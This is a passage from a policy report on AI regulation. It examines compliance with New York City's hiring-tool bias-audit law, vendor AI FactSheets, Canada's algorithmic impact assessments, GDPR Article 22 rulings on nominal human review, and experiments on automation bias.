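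Suppose recruiters score every applicant on the tool's ranking, work experience and a cover letter. The employer needs an audit if the ranking counts for 40 per cent of the marks and the others for 30 each, but not if all three count equally. Under the EU's draft guidelines, the same software would be high-risk in both cases.

An employer can easily misjudge whether the rule covers it. Its recruiters may sincerely say that the ranking is one factor among several, yet open only the top twenty CVs. The ranking alone would then eliminate a candidate placed 140th, so the law probably covers the tool at that stage. The rule's CV-screening example supports this reading, because the employer in it needs an audit even though people make the final hiring decision. But nobody could apply the test to a real employer without seeing how its recruiters work.

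Vague wording is only part of the problem. "More than any other criterion" is fairly precise for an employer with a scoring sheet, but the sheet is private, so outsiders couldn't check whether the rule applies even if the city sharpened the definition. Where recruiters have no scoring sheet, even the employer may not know how much weight they give the ranking.

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read 46 public comments on the draft rule from January 2023. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, while industry commenters wanted to keep it. The city kept the test but widened the definition of machine learning in the final rule.

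In a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, about 29 per position, and wrote that it needed data analytics to process them. It objected that the notice period would delay hiring. It didn't say whether its software met the definition of an automated employment decision tool, but an employer with that many applicants has good reason to have software screen them first.

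### What 155 students could find

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports the first systematic measurement, taken four months after enforcement began. Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a keen job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

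The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The researchers also added employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably made the 5 per cent figure too high for the kind of employer they studied. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices employers sent directly to applicants.

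Wright and colleagues call their result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit, and only some involve a violation.

| Why a student might have found nothing | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a covered tool but has not heard of the law | Yes |
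| It has decided that its tool is exempt | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It has an audit and sends notices by post or email | Not by leaving the notice off its website |
| It posted the material somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |

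Researchers can count employers that comply but not those that don't. They also can't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers use covered tools.

When the researchers contacted employers to check their results, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs in order to comply. The law had changed what that company did, but someone searching for its audits would find none.

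### Audits that stayed private

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that, in their experience, many and perhaps most of the tools on the market would fail that rule. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

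A lawyer might reasonably advise an employer that keeping a bad audit private is a smaller financial risk than publishing it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500. The total could be much larger if each tool, applicant or job advert counts as a separate violation, which the law doesn't specify. But publishing a ratio of 0.6 could give a rejected applicant or a federal agency evidence for a discrimination case, and no federal safe harbour protects the employer.

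Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023. One said the definition "creates huge loopholes", and others described clients who first asked whether an audit was worth the money. Auditors also struggled to get data from vendors, which cited trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. The law puts the duty on employers alone, so an employer that accepted the duty might still need help from a vendor that had no obligation to help.

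These witnesses have a stake in the law. Auditors would earn more if it were broader, and some of the researchers had sent the city comments as part of civil society groups. In the interviews, one auditor also said that the audits had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss responsible use, and another pitched the law to companies as a "golden opportunity to change things". Both auditors had a commercial interest in presenting the law this way, but their accounts resemble what Bamberger and Mulligan heard from privacy officers.

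The number of publicly posted bias audit reports seems to have grown slowly. By early November 2024, 16 months after enforcement began, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find 44 reports, covering 116 audits.

### What the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies. The department found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones in the same material, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The possible problems concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies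 had posted the results.

None of the 17 possible violations has been proved, and one company could account for several. All 32 companies had published an audit, because the department took their names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows how carefully the city checked companies that had posted an audit, but nothing about those that hadn't, which the city had barely looked for. If the city inspects only employers that post an audit, it has given employers another reason to decide that they are exempt.

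The department relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two about automated hiring tools in the period. Applicants rarely know that a tool has ranked them, and those who tried to complain might not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent went to the wrong place, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

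*Null Compliance* had stated that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the department had such powers and rarely used them. The department also did not consistently use the technical help available from the city's technology office when deciding whether the law covered a tool. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first".

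The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because the law makes non-compliance so hard to see. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and check bias audits more closely. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it would not study why so few people complained, set up a process to find violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had identified.

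### A more aggressive regulator

The department has changed considerably since then. Sam Levine, who previously ran the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau, became commissioner in early 2026. In May, he told the City Council that the department had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, its highest number ever (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He listed settlements and lawsuits involving delivery apps, fast-food restaurants, a storage company and a used-car dealer, but did not mention Local Law 144.

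The department may turn to hiring tools next. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacted them. Law firms have an interest in warning companies about enforcement, but the new staff and the lawsuits are real.

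The definition of a covered tool has stayed the same while the enforcer has become better funded and harder to predict, which is close to an ideal test of the view that active regulators produce investment. If the number of posted audits rises sharply in 2027, weak enforcement was probably holding it down. If employers instead write longer explanations of why their tools are exempt, the definition was the bigger obstacle.

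### Public bodies that report on themselves

Government agencies make a similar choice when they list their own AI systems, as New York City's agencies do for an annual report under another law, Local Law 35. A city spokesman told City & State (2026) that the March 2026 report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. He was responding to a further review by the State Comptroller. City & State and Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) both report that the review raised the issue of the city's reliance on agencies to report what they use.

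A record number of disclosed tools could mean that agencies have more tools or that they are disclosing more of the ones they already had. In interviews in seven cities, some officials did not know what AI their colleagues were using, which gives some reason to doubt that disclosures are complete. Public registers in the UK and the Netherlands have a similar limitation because the bodies that use the algorithms supply the entries. US federal agencies also judge which of their own AI uses are "high-impact" and need extra safeguards. In each case, a missing entry could mean that no system exists, that an official judged the system exempt, or that someone forgot to list it.

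Agencies probably have less to lose than employers by admitting that a rule covers a tool, since an entry in a list does not normally include selection rates that a plaintiff could use in court. Agencies are also easier to check, because an inspector could compare an agency's list with its invoices and software licences. This check would miss mainly tools that were free or came as updates to existing products. An inspector would need legal powers to obtain a private employer's purchase records.

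### Drawing the line somewhere else

Other states have written broader definitions. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, covers a tool whose output is "a substantial factor used to materially influence" an employment decision (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). New York's rule would not cover a ranking that counts for a third of the marks, but Connecticut's could well cover it. The employer must still judge how much influence the ranking has, and "substantial" is vaguer than New York's "more than any other".

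Illinois leaves employers less room to decide whether its rule covers them, because they must give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, however much weight they give it. The state's definition of AI is broad enough to include generative AI. But Illinois has postponed the detailed rules on what a notice must contain, so the duty itself is still unclear.

Neither state requires a bias audit. Connecticut lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a discrimination claim, so testing its tool may help an employer in court. In New York, an employer has to publish its results whatever they are, which makes testing riskier for employers with the most biased tools.

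### Unclear scope, weak enforcement or low penalties

Doubt about whether the law applied cannot explain all the noncompliance in New York. Employers that posted an audit had mostly accepted that the law covered them, yet the Comptroller found possible violations among them. Employers that paid for an audit of a covered tool and hid the result are very unlikely to have thought they were exempt. But both groups are small. For the large majority that posted no audit, the evidence fits about equally well with their being genuinely exempt, interpreting the law to suit themselves, or ignoring it.

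The symbolic view does not easily explain the low rate of posting. The employers Edelman studied created grievance procedures that no civil rights law required, but most of the employers in New York did not produce even the document that the law required. This is probably because a grievance procedure makes an employer look fair, while an impact ratio may make it look unfair. Employers did produce safer symbols. Some posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, though that is not enough to exempt them from the law, and one published a bias audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was exempt.

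The economic account explains the hidden audits more easily, and it suggests that the size of the fine was not the main problem. An employer that thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of paying the full $547,500 faces an expected fine of $5,475. Tripling the fine would raise that to $16,425, while increasing the chance to 10 per cent would raise it to $54,750. The city had found one problem in two years, so it had far more room to raise the chance than the fine. But if a posted audit could bring a lawsuit worth millions, an employer with a bad tool might not publish even then.

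Weak enforcement also keeps the rule's scope unclear. If the department had ruled on a few disputed tools, employers would have precedents to follow. Instead, each employer relies on its own lawyers' reading of "weighted more than any other criterion", which no published decision has contradicted.

An experiment could separate these causes. The department could get customer lists from the vendors of ranking tools, which would provide the missing count of employers that use them, and randomly divide those employers into four groups. It would send the first group worked examples showing when a ranking is covered, tell the second that inspectors would ask for its scoring sheets, remind the third of the maximum fine, and send the fourth nothing. If only the worked examples led to many new audits, unclear scope was the main cause. If only the threat of inspection did, that would point to weak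 enforcement. A response to the reminder about fines would suggest that employers had underestimated the penalty.

Researchers could also make a rougher comparison with Illinois by looking at national employers that use the same tool in Chicago and New York. If these employers routinely tell applicants about it in Chicago but not in New York, the New York definition is probably what lets them stay silent. But the two places also differ in who enforces the law and what an employer has to reveal. These differences could also explain the silence, since a low impact ratio is much more embarrassing to disclose than the use of a tool.

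Counting new audits would not be enough in either case. An employer that expects an inspector could cut the ranking's weight on its scoring sheet from 40 to 33 per cent and declare itself exempt, while its recruiters kept opening the same twenty CVs. The inspector would need the tool's rankings and the list of people interviewed to detect this.

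## Does required documentation change what is bought and used?

Most New York employers posted no bias audit, so there was little paperwork for researchers to judge. Vendors that sell AI to American local governments have produced more documentation. The GovAI Coalition asks them to complete an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about what a system is for, how the vendor trained it and how well it performs. No law requires a vendor to fill it in, but vendors must do so to join the coalition, and an agency can make it part of a tender.

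The form can change what a city buys only if the answers help officials tell a good tool from a bad one. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the answers revealed.

### What vendors wrote

The team collected 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers scored each form from one to three on several subjects, using a published scale for judging how open vendors are. A score of one meant "little to no relevant information". The two then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies.

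Vendors were best at explaining what their tools were for. Sixteen of the 39 got the top score for describing the intended use and its limits. Twenty-two got the lowest score for describing their training data. One wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying what the images showed. Ten more named the type of data, such as old permit files, but rarely the towns the files came from. A city therefore couldn't tell whether the data resembled its own.

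Twenty-one of the 39 vendors gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others gave a figure with little supporting evidence, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". One vendor reported a 70 to 90 per cent cut in report-writing time, which doesn't show whether the reports are accurate. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so officials could not easily compare products.

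Kuehnert and colleagues found that officials choosing between two products would often have had no performance figures to compare. They did not follow any purchases, so their study can't show whether a form ever led a city to reject a tool. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that forms are complete, and the researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the answers alone.

### Why vendors held back

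Several vendors worried that competitors could get their answers through freedom-of-information requests. "Everything's FOIAed," one said. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". These vendors were fairly sure their answers would become public, so their worry has little to do with legal ambiguity, and clearer AI law would not reassure them. Letting them submit test results in confidence might, though the public would then see less.

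Other vendors could not have answered fully even if they had wanted to, because they build their products on models such as GPT-4, and the companies that make those models don't tell them what the training data contained. A clearer duty on vendors would not give them that information. A frontier laboratory knows how it trained its own model, so it could not leave the question blank for this reason.

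Legal doubt probably explains some of the silence. Kuehnert and colleagues list legal risk and uncertainty about how readers will interpret an answer among the pressures on vendors. A vendor that doesn't know what standard a court will apply can't tell whether a modest gap in accuracy between groups will count against it in a later lawsuit.

But the forms look more like marketing than legal caution. Vendors promised "high accuracy" and systems that would "revolutionize government operations" without giving figures. A vendor that mainly feared lawsuits would also avoid exaggerated claims, because they carry legal risks. In interviews, vendors said they used the form to attract customers. Some buyers were happy with that. One city's finance specialist wanted to know what problem a tool solved, not how it worked.

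The open-ended questions let vendors choose what to report. A vendor asked about performance can report the time its product saves, whereas New York's hiring law specifies the ratios an auditor must calculate. The few audits that employers posted there included those ratios. Precise questions may therefore produce better answers, but from fewer organisations unless someone enforces the duty to reply.

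All nine vendor representatives interviewed came from firms with at most 200 staff, so we can't learn from the interviews why a company like Microsoft might hold back. The researchers volunteered with the coalition during the study, which gave them good access but also a connection to the form's sponsor.

### Turning a vague answer into a test

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful, because people on both sides said it started conversations that led to better information. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". The city and the vendor then worked together to improve the system, so in this one official's account, the document led to a change.

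A vague answer can also show a buyer what to ask next. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city could ask who the reviewers are, how long they spend on each case and how often they change the result. If the vendor doesn't know, the city could add a contract term requiring monthly figures on how often reviewers change results.

Customers of the vendor that claimed 90 per cent accuracy could test that claim. A city could ask the tool 200 questions that residents have sent in and that its staff can already answer. If the tool is 90 per cent accurate on such questions, it should get about 180 right, and a score below 172 or above 188 would be unusual. A score of 150 would mean that the vendor's figure doesn't hold in that city. Officials could then consider other vendors, or sign only if the contract let them leave without penalty when the tool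 fell below an agreed score.

The city would need staff with the time to run the test before anyone signs and the authority to act on a bad result. Reviewers in some of the cities in Johnson's earlier study lacked that authority.

### Paperwork inside AI companies

Companies that build AI write much more about their systems than they put on a customer's form. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of staff at such companies. In the early studies, teams often kept no record of how they had built or tested a system. Later studies describe documentation as routine work. Some staff have performance targets that include it, and some companies keep databases of failures reported by users.

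A database of failures can help an engineer find a fault, but staff in several studies worried that documentation was becoming a compliance exercise. A few studies looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied and there had been time to interpret them. Organisations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it. Edelman found much the same gap between policy and practice among employers.

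The review is stronger evidence of what staff say about documentation than of its effects. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants. The 28 studies with surveys averaged 201 respondents, and the 26 with workshops averaged 12 people. Only two studies ran controlled experiments, which are the best way to test whether a new documentation rule makes a product safer. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how people judge the industry's efforts.

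A small study that appeared too late for the review suggests why some documents get more attention than others. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at an AI start-up in November 2025. Eight staff, mostly engineers and software developers, discussed how the company might meet each of 14 duties drawn from the EU's AI Act and charted the resulting plans by benefit and effort.

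Staff valued the duty to keep logs because they already wanted a better way to trace errors that customers reported, and they set up one logging system for both purposes. Beyond compliance, they rated the benefit of formal technical documentation as "negligible", and they thought the required risk-management process would mainly serve auditors. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that staff engaged with duties that helped them understand and improve their system, but treated duties meant for outside checkers as box-ticking.

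Although staff valued the human oversight duty, their first planned step was to document existing controls with screenshots and diagrams. That may be sensible if the controls work, but the screenshots can't show whether anyone uses them.

Staff in the study also saw little use in some duties and found others unclear. They understood roughly what the risk-management process involved but still saw little point in it. With data governance, they couldn't work out what to do, because the start-up used other firms' models and did not train its own. The Act also provides for a simpler documentation template for small companies, but the template had not appeared eighteen months after the Act became law, so the start-up didn't know whether to write the long version or wait. Clearer rules would help with data governance and the template, but not with the risk-management process.

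Outsiders may still need documents that engineers find useless. A regulator cannot take a company's word that it manages risks well.

The study covered only eight people at one company, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, so participants were judging a colleague's project, and the researchers tracked the results for only eight weeks. The company was also a developer whose products were not high-risk, and a deployer's staff have different duties. The same reasoning might still apply to a deployer's staff. For example, a recruiter has more reason to keep careful records of when she overrules a ranking if those records help her get the tool's settings changed.

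Companies without a lawyer or a governance officer may turn to free online tools that are supposed to tell them what the AI Act requires. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, studied 12 of these. They ran six cases, including a CV-screening tool, through eight of the checkers and examined the 48 resulting reports. The reports often used uncertain or conditional language, and their advice often repeated the legal duty without specifying who should do what. Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance". A company unsure of the law can get such a report in minutes, file it, and still not know what to change.

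### Canada's compulsory assessments

Canada's federal government goes further than the GovAI Coalition. It requires an impact assessment for automated systems that make or support decisions about people's rights, benefits or interests, and it attaches heavier duties to riskier systems. The institution that wants to use the system answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page. The resulting score puts the system at one of four levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision.

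On paper, then, a high score changes how an institution may use a system, but early practice was weaker. In *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked for the Treasury Board Secretariat, counted five assessments published since the rules took effect in April 2019. Some appeared only after the system was in use, because the rules didn't say when to publish. The Secretariat oversees the rules and had disciplined nobody for breaking them.

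Unclear wording also affected which systems institutions thought they had to assess. The rules covered systems that "recommend or make" a decision, which some readers took to exempt systems with a smaller role. The Treasury Board had meant to include even software that reads text from an applicant's documents. Bitar and colleagues proposed replacing "recommend" with "support". They also gave more innocent reasons for the low count, including the pandemic and the exclusion of systems that institutions had built or bought before April 2020.

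*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that amendments in 2023 required institutions to publish both the assessment and the findings of any outside expert review before launch. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that there were 22 published assessments by August 2024. The government's first general AI register, released in November 2025, listed 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that the register's entries rarely explained how staff learned to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures.

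The difference between 22 and 409 doesn't measure non-compliance, because many of the registered systems only search, translate or summarise, and 44 per cent were still in development. Existing systems also had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), so a count taken after that date would be a fairer test of compliance.

There is little evidence that the assessments have altered or stopped projects. Neither Bitar and colleagues nor Kaye names a case where this happened. Kaye interviewed Hall and Deshaies, two of the three officials who had written the review, and they had good reason to mention a success. They told her that the assessments had improved, especially when lawyers and subject specialists helped write them, but better assessments do not necessarily make systems safer.

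However, the public record would leave out some of the most important successes. An institution only has to publish its assessment before launch, so if the assessment persuades it to abandon a project, it may publish nothing. Smaller changes are also hard to trace. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that sorts employment insurance claims list random manual checks among the safeguards, but officials may have planned those checks before they saw the questionnaire. To find out, researchers would need the first draft of the project plan as well as the final assessment.

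Outside pressure has a clearer record of stopping projects. Carnegie UK Trust (2022) describes research which found that cancellations of government systems often followed community opposition, legal action or investigative reporting. Published assessments can help the people who apply that pressure. Kaye reports that a document published with one Canadian assessment helped immigration lawyers learn that travel history and country of origin affected how a work-permit tool sorted applicants. The lawyers could use this information to question decisions, even if writing the document had changed nothing inside the department.

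### Telling a working document from a defensive one

The date of a document shows which decisions it could have affected. An employer that assesses a ranking tool before signing the contract can still choose another tool, but after signing it can usually only change the settings or stop using the tool. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allows publication at any time before launch, which may be too late to affect the purchase of a system from a vendor. A document that is in use should also show later updates, because systems change. The directive requires institutions to update an assessment when a system's functions or scope change.

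A working document also records specific problems. A note that the tool missed 12 of 40 well-qualified women in a trial gives the vendor something to investigate, while a general warning that AI can make mistakes protects the employer but doesn't help anyone fix the tool. A file with no adverse findings could mean that the tool is good, that nobody tested it, or that a lawyer advised against writing the results down, so an inspector should ask for the raw test results as well as the report.

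The strongest sign is an action that followed from a finding. Suppose the employer's record shows the first trial on 3 March, a change by the vendor on 10 March that stopped the tool from penalising career breaks, a second trial on 24 March that missed only three of the 40 women, and the employer's signature on 2 April. The file in the worked example on liability, which reduced the employer's legal risk but prevented no harm, would contain nothing like this. If the record went straight from the first trial to the signature, it would show that the employer had bought a tool it knew to be faulty, which would help a rejected applicant's lawyer more than the employer.

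## Does the human reviewer change decisions?

An employer can find faults in a tool by testing it before purchase, but usually relies on a person to catch its mistakes once it is in use. The law sometimes gives the employer a reason to appoint this reviewer whether or not the reviewer catches any mistakes.

### One word in a data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

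A tool that rejects job applicants on its own could easily fall under Article 22. But if a recruiter clicks "confirm" on each rejection, the employer can argue that the decisions are no longer *solely* automated and that it owes applicants none of the article's safeguards. A recruiter who spends three seconds on each click can confirm 1,200 rejections in an hour, which costs far less than running an appeals process. An employer could do this in good faith, since a lawyer asked how to stay outside Article 22 might well suggest adding a person, and the article doesn't specify how much that person must do.

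### Courts look behind the reviewer

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this defence in April 2023. Uber had cut off several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud, and it said that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to *Uber judgment*, a note on the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's internal rules required the team to look at facts beyond the software's output before confirming a fraud.

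The court held that Uber's decisions about three of the four drivers were exclusively automated and broke Article 22. It was not persuaded that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, notes that there was no example of a driver the team had spoken to before deciding whether to make a temporary block permanent. A lower court had accepted the human reviews, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' side.

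Edelman and her colleagues found that American judges often inferred fair treatment from the mere existence of a procedure. The Amsterdam judges instead asked for evidence that the procedure had done something. If other courts follow them, a written review policy will be a much weaker defence. But two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same risk team, so a company could not have known in advance whether its reviewers would satisfy a court.

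In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the Schufa case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with another way to avoid Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after Schufa, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. Schufa argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency would not have to explain the score to applicants and the lender would be unable to.

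The CJEU relied on a German judge's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". As Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out, the banks' behaviour therefore turned the score into a decision. A court that applied this reasoning to a vendor's ranking would want to know how often recruiters depart from the ranking, but the CJEU gave no figure for "almost all". An employer could respond by giving recruiters the time and authority to disagree, or by having them change a few rankings each month just to create a record of disagreement.

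In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions to suspend or remove drivers. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions*, a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations* reports that the case covers 2018 to 2022 and that Uber denies ever automating permanent removals.

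This fine was for having no reviewer at all, rather than a nominal one. The drivers who won in 2023 obtained an order for information about the decisions, and when Uber failed to comply, a court ordered it to pay €584,000, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. That sum is not directly comparable to the fine, which covers far more drivers and a different breach. Still, a cautious company might conclude that its first priority is to have somebody in the process, and its second is to make sure that this person does something.

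### A reviewer does not take a tool out of the AI Act

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems remove part of this incentive, since adding a reviewer does not by itself make a ranking tool exempt. The Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a listed use is high-risk, however much power the reviewer has. Bauer reads the guidelines more narrowly, as making this point about reviewers who cannot overturn the output.

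Human involvement can matter only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. Software that shows an official the relevant legal provisions may count as preparatory, but software that recommends an outcome for a particular case does not. Another exemption covers systems that look for unusual patterns in decisions people have already made. These systems must not replace or influence those decisions without "proper" human review, which the Commission takes to mean a meaningful review of everything the first decision-maker considered.

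Adding a person may take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, while the AI Act will require the employer to appoint a person because its tool is covered. A nominal reviewer could therefore help the employer avoid Article 22 and appear to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on what the high-risk duties require in practice, and these will affect the quality of review more than the rules on classification will.

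### Two cases from practice

From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only about 0.58 per cent of cases. The explanations included lack of time, fear of trouble with managers and faith in the computer's objectivity. Poland dropped the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for it.

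The Polish figure could understate how often staff disagreed with the profile. The profile depended partly on answers that staff entered during an interview, so a staff member who expected an unfair result could have adjusted an answer instead of overriding the profile afterwards. That would have changed the decision without appearing in the statistics.

ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program picked out treatments that didn't match the listed diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. They may have spent longer on some claims, but that average leaves almost no time for opening patients' files.

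Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software rather than AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster for routine treatment. Customers sued in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that their policies entitled them to a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether Cigna had done anything wrong.

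If Cigna's customers are right that their policies promised a doctor would decide, the case also shows that nominal review can happen without legal ambiguity. Such a promise is fairly clear about who must be involved, but it doesn't specify what the doctor must look at, so a signature can appear to fulfil it.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. It depends on the tool as well as on the reviewers. If e is the tool's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, and w the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change, then

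override rate = c × e + w × (1 − e)

Very different reviewers can produce a rate close to the Polish one. The figures below are invented.

| Reviewers | Tool's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, with a very accurate tool | 0.6% | 100% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Weak, with a fairly accurate tool | 2% | 30% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Almost useless, with a bad tool | 20% | 3% | 0% | 0.6% |
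| Changing outputs at random | 2% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

We therefore can't tell from the Polish figure whether job-centre staff were failing without knowing how often the profiles were wrong. If one profile in ten was wrong, staff missed at least 94 per cent of the errors, but if only one in 200 was wrong, they may have caught them all.

A high override rate is no better as proof. Recruiters will have one if they replace good rankings with their own prejudices, or if their manager has told them to change 5 per cent of rankings. If a regulator set a minimum override rate, reviewers would probably override just enough decisions to meet it.

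The time spent on each case is more informative, because some decisions are made too quickly for real review, however accurate the tool is. Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. But a slow reviewer may not be checking anything either, so a short review time is stronger evidence of nominal review than a long one is of good review.

### What experiments say about following the machine

Cigna's doctors spent so little time on each case that the software could hardly have misled them. Reviewers who do look at each case can still trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias.

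A 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington resembles the hiring example. They asked 528 people to choose between applicants for 16 occupations, using CVs of controlled quality. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured applicants of one race. People chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice, but when the advice was biased, they chose the favoured group up to 90 per cent of the time.

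The participants were not choosing for a real employer, and experienced recruiters might resist biased recommendations more. But experience may not help when applicants are similarly qualified, because each biased recommendation looks reasonable and the bias appears only across many decisions. A careful recruiter who reads one shortlist at a time might therefore never notice it.

Training may not protect people either. In another 2025 experiment, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six patient cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All of the doctors had taken a course in using AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for those given sound advice. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.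 It does show that trained professionals can still follow bad advice, which is a concern for employers that plan to rely on AI literacy courses.

Bauer cites an earlier study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure is a share of errors, not of scans, so the clinicians may still have made fewer mistakes with AI than without it.

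The AI Act addresses automation bias by promoting awareness of it, and gives the vendor most of the responsibility for this. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of responsibility does not match the causes of the bias. A vendor can design a clearer screen, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where reviewers' motivation and working conditions also matter. They add that it will be hard to prove in court that a reviewer was biased, because for many decisions nobody knows what the right answer would have been. This is true of hiring, where the employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

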